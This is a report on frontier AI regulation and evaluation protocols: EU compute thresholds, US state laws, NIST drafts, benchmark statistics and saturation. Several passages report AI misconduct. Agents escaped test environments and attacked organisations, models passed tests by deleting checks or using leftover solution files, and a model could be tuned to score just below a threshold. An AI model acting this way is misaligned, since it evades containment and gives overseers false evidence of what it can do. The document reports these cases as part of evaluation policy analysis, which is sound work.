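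The second formula is an approximation for large language models of the common "dense" type, which use all their parameters for every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model.

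The annex also specifies what to count, which can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, of which 1 trillion are synthetic. The developer generated 8 trillion synthetic tokens privately with an earlier model of the same size and discarded all but the best 1 trillion. Generating text needs only the first two operations per parameter.

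| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (7 × 10<sup>12</sup>) | 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Generating the synthetic text | 2 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) | 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| **Total** | | **1.16 × 10<sup>25</sup>** |

The developer has to notify the Commission and report a total of 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If it counted only the synthetic text it kept, the total would be 8.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and the presumption would not apply. The guidelines also count the discarded text, because the developer had to generate all the text to select the best part.

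Safety tests, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data don't count toward the threshold. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger "parent" model, developers can also leave out the parent's training. A distilled model can therefore stay below the threshold even if it gained much of its ability from a parent far above it. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds.

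Providers may use any method of estimation if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The true figure behind an estimate of 8.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> could therefore be about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Unlike a wind-farm developer in Germany, a provider doesn't have to add a margin before comparing its estimate with the threshold. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run. Providers whose estimate is below the threshold have to monitor their compute use and notify the Commission if the total rises above it.

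### From compute to capability

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It has to provide the evidence, which can include benchmark results or forecasts of them. It can't rely on its safeguards, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs assessment and monitoring. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission expects the standard of comparison to rise as models improve, so a score that rules out an exemption one year could be unremarkable two years later.

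The threshold doesn't rise automatically. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk.

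The Commission can change the compute threshold, or add benchmarks, through a delegated act, which is quicker than amending the law. A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models, but it would exempt models still capable of serious harm, because the compute needed to reach a given ability tends to fall as training methods improve. Benchmarks would measure ability more directly, but the Commission would have to settle the details of a protocol, such as prompts, tools and scoring. An advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before the model exists.

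### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect.

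*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The European Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the test. If it appoints an outside expert, it has to consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

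The regulation describes how the Commission gets access to a model, but doesn't prescribe a test protocol. A provider may comment on the choice of expert, and has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine. But the provider can't check beforehand whether its model would pass, as a road builder can with a noise calculation. A dispute over a fine might therefore become one over whether the Commission's test was state of the art.

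The first cases concern incidents during testing. In late August the AI Office sent requests for information on safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, as Arab 48 reported. It did not name them, and a request does not establish a violation. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. OpenAI had disclosed that its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information.

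The Act's exemptions for research make it unclear whether it covers such incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the rules don't apply to a model in testing unless it leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers take the narrower view that the Act covers only models already on the market.

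The incidents also suggest that a protocol for testing hacking ability needs rules on containment as well as the usual rules on prompts and scoring. The code requires testers to bring out a model's strongest abilities and to use a version with few safeguards, which improves the measurement but makes an escape more harmful. The code asks for appropriate security during evaluations and lists isolated computing environments among its measures, but does not specify how strong the isolation must be.

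### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act rely mainly on publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53.

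| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
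| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The model in the calculation above, with 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would be subject to the EU's extra duties and exempt from both state laws. SB 53 counts operations used in the original training and in later modifications such as fine-tuning, but it has no annex like the Commission's specifying whether operations used to generate discarded synthetic data count. This omission matters less while few developers are close to the threshold. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

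SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The framework must explain the developer's thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, and how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. The developer must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments.

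The law therefore doesn't require any particular test, but it makes the developer's choice enforceable. If a company promises to run a biological weapons test before each release and then skips it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. A company that promises less has less to breach, although competitors, journalists and the public can compare companies' documents. The duty to explain the use of standards works as a very loose general reference. Once a recognised evaluation protocol exists, a developer that ignores it would struggle to write a convincing explanation.

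The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It did not prescribe a test method, but outsiders could have found errors in a company's procedure. The amended act instead relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, overseen by a new office in the state's financial regulator.

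### A secret benchmark in Washington

US Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, provides for a government test with a threshold, but the test is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order instructs national security officials to build a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability. A model that meets the classified threshold is a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

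Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has had stronger means of persuasion. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

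Security is a serious reason for keeping the benchmark secret. A good test of hacking ability may contain unpatched weaknesses or methods of attack that the government doesn't want criminals or other states to learn. Publishing the threshold would show foreign services which abilities worry American officials. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, or adjust the model's behaviour to score just below the threshold.

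These reasons apply most strongly to the tasks. NIST keeps its face photographs from developers but publishes how it scores the results, so a vendor knows what its software has to achieve. An agency could similarly publish the kinds of task, the tools a model receives and the method of scoring, while keeping the individual tasks classified. The EU's code also mentions "proxy evaluations", which replace classified material with harmless tasks. These are easier to share, but somebody with clearance still has to check that success on the harmless task predicts success on the real one.

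The Federation of American Scientists criticises the concentration of authority more than the secrecy. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. A benchmark that is too easy would send harmless models to review, while one with poor elicitation would miss dangerous models. Engineers found the error in the German wind-farm method by checking a published formula, which nobody outside the government can do with a classified benchmark.

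The organisation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers' money. Officials would still make the final decision. The organisation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because there are no public criteria for who gets early access to the strongest models.

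The centres would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the government, since they depend on federal contracts and already work with the agencies whose benchmark they would review. They could still find technical errors, which is the main purpose of the proposal. It is less certain that they would publicly contradict the NSA. Alternatively, one agency could write the benchmark and another could apply it, though both might share the same assumptions about how attackers use AI.

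Regulations could not refer to a classified benchmark the way they refer to ordinary technical standards. US agencies can incorporate a document into a regulation only if it is reasonably available to the people it affects, and the EU's Court of Justice requires free access to harmonised standards. The order avoids this problem because it formally only asks developers to cooperate. If Congress made the review compulsory, it would have to decide how a company could challenge a result it isn't allowed to examine.

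### Auditors before standards

The White House has also obtained commitments about how companies manage themselves. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

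Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules, are due by 31 January 2027. For AI testing, these controls could include a rule that nobody releases a model until a safety team has signed off the results.

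An auditor checking such controls can establish that a company ran every test in its plan, recorded the scores and sent them to the right people, even if the tests badly underestimate what the model can do. To judge the tests themselves, the auditor would need an agreed protocol to compare them with, but the deadlines so far concern only the companies' controls. Companies also have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may sign contracts without knowing what the auditors will have to check.

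## Shared evaluation protocols for frontier models

An auditor needs an agreed method for judging an AI company's tests. Government institutes and private organisations have begun to write such methods. The two most general documents are the best-practice advice that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 and the draft it builds on, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, released the draft in January 2026 and accepted comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary, voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who test AI systems.

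Both documents deal with automated benchmark tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers.

### From a question to a score

Suppose a health ministry hires a testing firm to find out whether an AI model gives correct advice on combining medicines. The firm first writes down the purpose of the test and exactly what it will measure, which the Network calls the "measurement construct". "Medical knowledge" is too vague to test, so the firm might instead write "correct answers to questions about interactions between two prescription drugs, without internet access". The firm should also record what it leaves out, such as patients who take five drugs at once, because this limits what it can claim from the score. If some questions require difficult arithmetic as well as pharmacology, the firm should measure the two skills separately.

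Next the firm looks for an existing benchmark and reads some of the questions to check whether they match the construct. If all the strong models score 98%, the benchmark is too easy to tell them apart. If the questions are public, the model may have seen them in training, so a benchmark with private questions or answers is safer. A human baseline also helps, since a score of 10% may be poor or excellent depending on how pharmacists do on the same questions.

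Automatic grading can influence this choice, because software can easily check whether a model picked the right multiple-choice answer but has more trouble judging whether an explanation would mislead a worried patient. A firm may therefore drift towards questions that are easy to grade. The Network advises testers to decide deliberately whether to automate, and to compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample.

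The firm then designs the protocol itself. It should score every model in the same way, but how far it standardises the prompts depends on the purpose. To choose between three models for a public website, it could give all three the same prompt, worded the way patients write. To find out how much harm a model could do, it should look for the prompt that works best with that model, because a badly chosen prompt can make a capable model look harmless. Road-noise guidelines don't have this problem, because measuring traffic noise involves no prompt. A law on dangerous capabilities would have to prescribe how testers search for a good prompt rather than the prompt itself.

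Elicitation of this kind can inflate the score if the firm keeps adjusting the prompt and reports the score on the same questions, because the prompt may suit only those questions. The Network therefore recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With a benchmark of 400 questions, the firm might use 4, 296 and 100. This protects against an inflated score but makes the result less precise. For a score of 88%, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about 6 percentage points with 100 questions, compared with about 3 with all 400. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, so testers with small benchmarks have to decide for themselves how to balance the risk of inflation against the loss of precision.

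The firm also has to choose and record the settings of the model:

| Setting | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls the randomness of answers | Answers differ between runs, even at a temperature of zero |
| Reasoning effort | More effort generally improves the score and costs more |
| Provider that runs the model | Some providers use a compressed version or limit how much text the model can process |
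| Safeguards | A model that refuses to answer scores low whatever it knows |
| Internet access | The model may find the benchmark's answers online |

CAISI considers internet access a particularly important decision, as Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reported.

A model's score also depends on how the evaluator counts repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain task in 30% of its attempts, and the firm lets it try five times. If the firm reports the average, the expected score is 30%. If one success in five attempts is enough, the chance of solving the task rises to 83%. If the model has to succeed in most of the five attempts, the chance falls to 16%. Each measure suits a different purpose. The second is relevant to a criminal who can keep trying until something works, while the third is closer to what a hospital needs. A contract that requires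 the model to "solve 80% of tasks" therefore also has to specify how to count repeated attempts.

Before the full test, the firm should run a small one and read the records of what the model did. Models sometimes get high scores without solving the task, for example by deleting a check that their program fails or by finding a solution file the testers forgot to remove. Software faults can also make scores too low. The Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores to check whether the provider is running the model badly. This works only if those scores are reliable, and the developer has an interest in reporting high ones.

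The firm should keep complete records of the model version, the provider, the code and the settings, and number each version of the test. In the Network's example numbering system, a change from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 corrects a bug, while 2.0.0 marks a significant change in design. With such numbers, the parties to a contract could accept corrections automatically and negotiate about redesigns. Users of the offshore wind standard J101 and the US nuclear code could not easily do this.

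### What the two documents leave open

Neither the Network's document nor the NIST draft sets a pass mark. The Network's document advises testers to report the uncertainty of a score, but doesn't explain what a ministry should conclude from a score of 88%, for example. The NIST draft goes further, with a part on analysing and reporting results. It recommends that testers share the details of an evaluation and limit their claims to what the benchmark supports.

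Both documents also leave out large areas of testing. The Network's document excludes safeguard tests, uplift studies and assessments by experts, and it refers readers elsewhere for AI agents. The NIST draft covers agents, but only in automated benchmarks. According to Smith, the draft describes such benchmarks as less effective for subjective tasks, changing conditions and work that involves people.

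Researchers at Princeton University argue that even within its scope the draft pays too little attention to reliability. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five attempts at each task. Two agents that each complete 70 of 100 office tasks have the same accuracy but can differ in reliability. If one always fails at the same 30 tasks, its owner can give those to a person, but if the other fails at different tasks each time, its owner has to check everything.

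The researchers found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have testers vary the wording of tasks, simulate technical faults and ask the agent how confident it is. They call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They also found that wrong answer keys in one customer-service benchmark distorted the results by making an agent that was confident and right look overconfident.

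Safety during the test is another gap. After AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work. A tester who followed only a measurement protocol could miss these steps.

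Two firms could both meet a contract requirement to test "in accordance with NIST AI 800-2" and get different scores, because the draft mostly tells testers to make deliberate choices and document them. The documentation would make it much easier to find out why the scores differed, but an insurer needs comparable scores more than an explanation. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons points out that evaluation results increasingly inform certification and insurance, and asks NIST to address evaluation for those purposes.

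### Accuracy on the test and accuracy in general

A score of 90% on 200 questions can be read as a model's accuracy on those 200 or as an estimate of its accuracy on all similar questions. The ministry wants to know the second. In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, a statistical report on this difference. *New Report*, NIST's summary, calls the first quantity "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

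Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different uncertainties. Suppose a model always answers 180 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, and repeating the test would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another 200 questions might have been harder.

If the questions are a random sample, the uncertainty of the generalized accuracy, expressed as a standard error, is roughly

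SE = √(σ<sub>b</sub>²/n + σ<sub>w</sub>²/(n × k))

Here n is the number of questions and k is the number of times the model answers each one. σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance between questions, because some are harder for the model than others, and σ<sub>w</sub>² is the variance between repeated answers to the same question. Suppose the true rate is 88% and the two variances are equal. With 200 questions answered once each, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 1.7. More repetitions cannot reduce it below 1.6, because the number of questions stays the same.

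CAISI and its colleagues at NIST applied several statistical methods to the results of 22 frontier models on three well-known benchmarks. The usual simple calculation overstated the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Its margins of error were valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on such questions in general, but collecting repeated answers to each question narrowed them. A generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question, narrowed them further but required more assumptions. The distinction between the two kinds of accuracy can affect a purchase, because two AI models may differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence is too weak to show that one is better at such questions in general.

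The analysis also found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the chemistry questions were the hardest for the models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI. On two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83%. That average alone would not show that the models answered individual questions about data tables more consistently than individual logic questions.

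Suppose the ministry requires the model to be right on at least 90% of all such questions, and approves it if it answers 180 of 200 correctly. If the questions are a random sample and each answer is independent, a model with a true accuracy of 88% will still pass about 23% of the time. With 2,000 questions and the same 90% pass mark, it would pass about 0.3% of the time.

The ministry could also require a higher score on the same test. With a pass mark of 188, or 94%, a model whose true rate is exactly 90% has only about a 3% chance of passing, so a model below the required rate will rarely pass.

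| True rate | Chance of at least 180 correct | Chance of at least 188 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 23% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 56% | 3% |
| 92% | 88% | 18% |
| 96% | almost 100% | 94% |

The stricter mark protects patients, but it also rejects a model with a true rate of 92%, which is good enough, about four times out of five. The law or contract has to set the mark, just as it has to set the margin on wind-farm noise forecasts. Longer tests reduce both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. If the test measures a danger, such as hacking ability, the cautious choice is a lower mark, so the extra duties should begin at a score below the level that causes concern.

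Allowing repeated attempts weakens any pass mark. If a developer may give the 200-question test to a model three times, with new questions each time, a model with a true rate of 88% has about a 54% chance of passing at least once. A rule therefore needs to limit attempts or combine the results of all of them.

### Testing the same model in several countries

Accredited laboratories check their work by measuring the same thing and comparing results. The Network's members have done something similar in three joint exercises. A noise laboratory can usually compare its result with a known value, but nobody knows the "true" safety of an AI model. The exercises can therefore show where procedures lead to different results, but not which result is right.

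Experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, faithfulness to the facts in a given text, and skills in several languages.

In the second, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a test of whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, and Australia contributed, according to the Network's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. An AI judge and people both graded the answers.

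The results and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. Translation also caused errors. A literal translation can turn a realistic request into an odd one, and a model that handles the odd version safely may fail on the sentence a local person would write. The participants concluded that prompts need to fit the local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions. A protocol that specifies only the English questions would leave each country to decide how to adapt the prompts and instruct its graders.

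The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The Network's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity work. The testers used open and proprietary models and tasks from public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and put less weight on the scores.

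Agents are harder to test consistently because they act over many steps. One laboratory may stop an agent after 50 steps and another after 500, and the second will probably record more successes. In separate work on hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that agents succeed more often with larger budgets. Testers must also decide what counts as a leak. Agents sometimes mishandled sensitive data during ordinary work, without an attacker, because they did not recognise that it was sensitive. Singapore and South Korea later tested this problem together.

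The British and American institutes have worked together most closely. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and UK AISI lists both tests among its publications. They also wrote a joint guide to analysing records of AI tests. In July 2026 they assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as the release date and 27 July as the date by which the company planned to publish the model's weights. The institutes had little time, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

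Joint work by two governments makes a result more credible, particularly to countries without their own institute, but it does not yet give developers a test they can prepare for. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards CAISI would use under its agreements with AI companies. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that CAISI would need to define and publish what it tests for.

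### NIST's tests on hidden data

NIST has long tested face recognition software on photographs that developers cannot see. In July 2026 it started a similar programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), for other kinds of AI. Organisations can submit a task with a dataset that nobody else has access to, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes each model's name and scores, along with the metric and the uncertainty.

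The programme began with three tests and the results of a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first uses are quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. These scientific and industrial tasks are so far unrelated to the large-scale dangers that concern the EU and California. NIST plans to eventually expand the programme to hundreds of tasks over four phases, depending on capacity and interest. It treats the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, the category of sensitive information that the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause protects.

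Keeping test questions hidden prevents developers from training on them, but only if the model runs where the developer can't see the questions. If a company offers its best model only through its own servers, testers have to send the questions there, and the company could in principle read them. Testers would need either a copy of the model or a binding promise that the company will not keep the questions.

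The programme's road map (NIST 2026) has a version number, a date and a log of changes, so a law could refer to it precisely. But the law would also have to specify a task, which Virginia's face recognition act did only vaguely. NIST warns that results on the current tasks do not predict performance on new ones, because there are still too few datasets. A purchasing office would ignore this warning if it chose a model for medical records because of its score on videos.

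### Measuring what people can do with a model

NIST published a draft on uplift studies, Special Publication 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the draft and uses the administration's term "SI" instead of "AI".

Most uplift studies are randomised trials, which assign access to the model at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework that draws on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It takes four kinds of validity from an established textbook and adds a fifth principle about transparency, repeatability and verification. The four kinds of validity concern whether the difference between the groups is larger than chance would produce, whether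 the model caused it, whether the task measures the skill in question, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings.

Answering the first question takes a large study. Suppose again that 30% of novices succeed at a hacking task with a model and 20% with a search engine. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points, so the study could not rule out that the model made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of ten points, the testers would need about 290 people in each group, all with similar skills. They would also have to make sure that the search-engine group did not secretly use a chatbot.

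A small uplift study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" from 100 participants even if its model is dangerous, so a protocol should require a minimum sample size, or at least require developers to report the range of effects the study could not rule out.

In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomized controlled trials of people using AI. They found methodological problems at every stage of the trials and some emerging solutions, including standard task libraries and test infrastructure with version numbers. A shared library would let a regulator compare two companies' studies. Version numbers matter because a company may update its model during a trial, which can take months.

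The new uplift draft belongs to the same family of documents as SP 800-171, NIST's cybersecurity catalogue. SP 800-171 became compulsory for defence contractors when the Pentagon named it in a contract clause, and an agency could make the uplift document compulsory in the same way once it is final.

### A graded benchmark, a software tool and a protocol for agents

The industry consortium MLCommons published the safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024. It tests how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons published half of the first version's 24,000 prompts for practice and kept the other half hidden for the official test, in which a group of AI models grades the answers.

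AILuminate also has grades, which most other benchmarks lack. A chatbot with fewer than 0.1% unacceptable answers is "excellent". The other grades are relative to a reference system. A chatbot with less than half as many unacceptable answers as the reference is "very good", one with up to one and a half times as many is "good", one with up to three times as many is "fair", and one with more than that is "poor".

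The version therefore matters. If a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 1% of the prompts and the reference system does so for 1.5%, the chatbot is graded "good". If MLCommons later chose a safer reference system with a rate of 0.6%, the same chatbot would be only "fair". A contract that required a "good" grade without naming the version would leave it unclear which comparison applies, as a requirement for "five stars" does for cars. An undated reference to the benchmark would keep the requirement in line with the market, but the supplier would bear the risk of a change in the reference system.

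Inspect, which the UK's AISI maintains, is software for running tests. Its users define a set of tasks, how the model should work on them and how to score its answers. Two teams that run the same task file with the same version of Inspect and the same settings match each other's procedure far more closely than they could by following a written description. UK AISI reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and related tools, including one for hacking tests. The Network recommends such frameworks, including Singapore's Moonshot, because they reduce programming errors and make tests easier for others to repeat.

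Software such as Inspect can specify a protocol precisely, but the protocol may still be a useless test. Inspect's releases are numbered, so a contract could name one, but it would also have to name the versions of the task file and the model, because each of the three can change separately.

METR, a California non-profit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, published an example protocol for testing agents in 2024. Testers first improve the agent on practice tasks and then run it on separate test tasks. They read the records of failed attempts and separate real failures, which show that the model lacks an ability, from spurious ones, which have causes that a determined user could remove, such as a broken tool or a refusal.

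How testers sort failures can change the result considerably. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks and testers judge 15 of the 60 failures spurious. The result is 40% if they count every task, 47% (40 of 85) if they exclude the spurious failures, and 55% if they assume the agent would have succeeded in all 15. A regulator worried about danger would prefer the last figure, but a protocol has to require that method in advance, because a developer will be tempted to choose the first. METR called its document an example, and it works better as a description of a careful procedure than as a text for a law to cite.

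### Who maintains the documents, and who refers to them

| Document or tool | Maintained by | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice on automated evaluation | International Network | Published in July 2026, with other topics possible in later documents |
| NIST AI 800-2 | CAISI, now CAISSI | First public draft of January 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | CAISSI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Report of February 2026 |
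| NIST SP 2400-801 | CAISSI | First public draft of November 2026 |
| AITE | NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division | Road map 1.0 with a change log; tests added over time |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Numbered versions, with grades tied to a reference system |
| Inspect | UK AISI | Numbered software releases |
| Example protocol for agents | METR | Published in 2024, followed by further advice in 2025 |

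No law or published government contract is known to require any of these protocols, but the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 leave room for them.

American purchasing rules may be the first to refer to shared AI evaluation protocols. CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA) plan to write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. A draft GSA contract clause would let the government test a supplier's AI for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government", but it doesn't name a test method. A supplier that signed it could not know beforehand which questions its model would be asked, how many it had to answer correctly, or whether it could have a second attempt.

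## How frontier AI tests go out of date or mislead

A purchasing clause that fixed the questions, the pass mark and the number of attempts would still depend on the quality of the test. A test for frontier models can become too easy within a year or two, and its score can be too high or too low for reasons that don't show in the number. Engineers know most of these problems, and some of their remedies also work for AI.

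### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes this happening to the multiple-choice exam MMLU. GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 91.8% in late 2024, above the estimated 89.8% for human experts. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, the best systems had reached 96–97% by mid-2026.

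Standards take longer to write than most benchmarks last:

| Document or test | Time |
|---|---|
| GLUE, an early language benchmark | Useful for about two years |
| MMLU | Useful for about four years |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | Useful for about two years |
| SWE-bench Verified | Heading for about two years |
| ISO or IEC standard | Usually up to three years to write, then up to five between reviews |
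| European standard | About six years to write, on average |

The GPQA figure comes from Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, whose host estimated that most benchmarks now last only months. A standards committee that chose a benchmark at the start of its work could find it useless by the time it publishes the standard.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 widely used text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the error they would expect from a test of that length:

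R = (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>5</sub>) / SE

S = e<sup>−R²</sup>

Here s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>5</sub> are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference. S lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers call saturation high when S is at least 0.7. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, including about 43% of those less than two years old. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

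The count of 29 depends on how the researchers estimated the error. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 93% on 400 questions. With the square root, S is 0.84 and the benchmark counts as highly saturated, but with the full number S is 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

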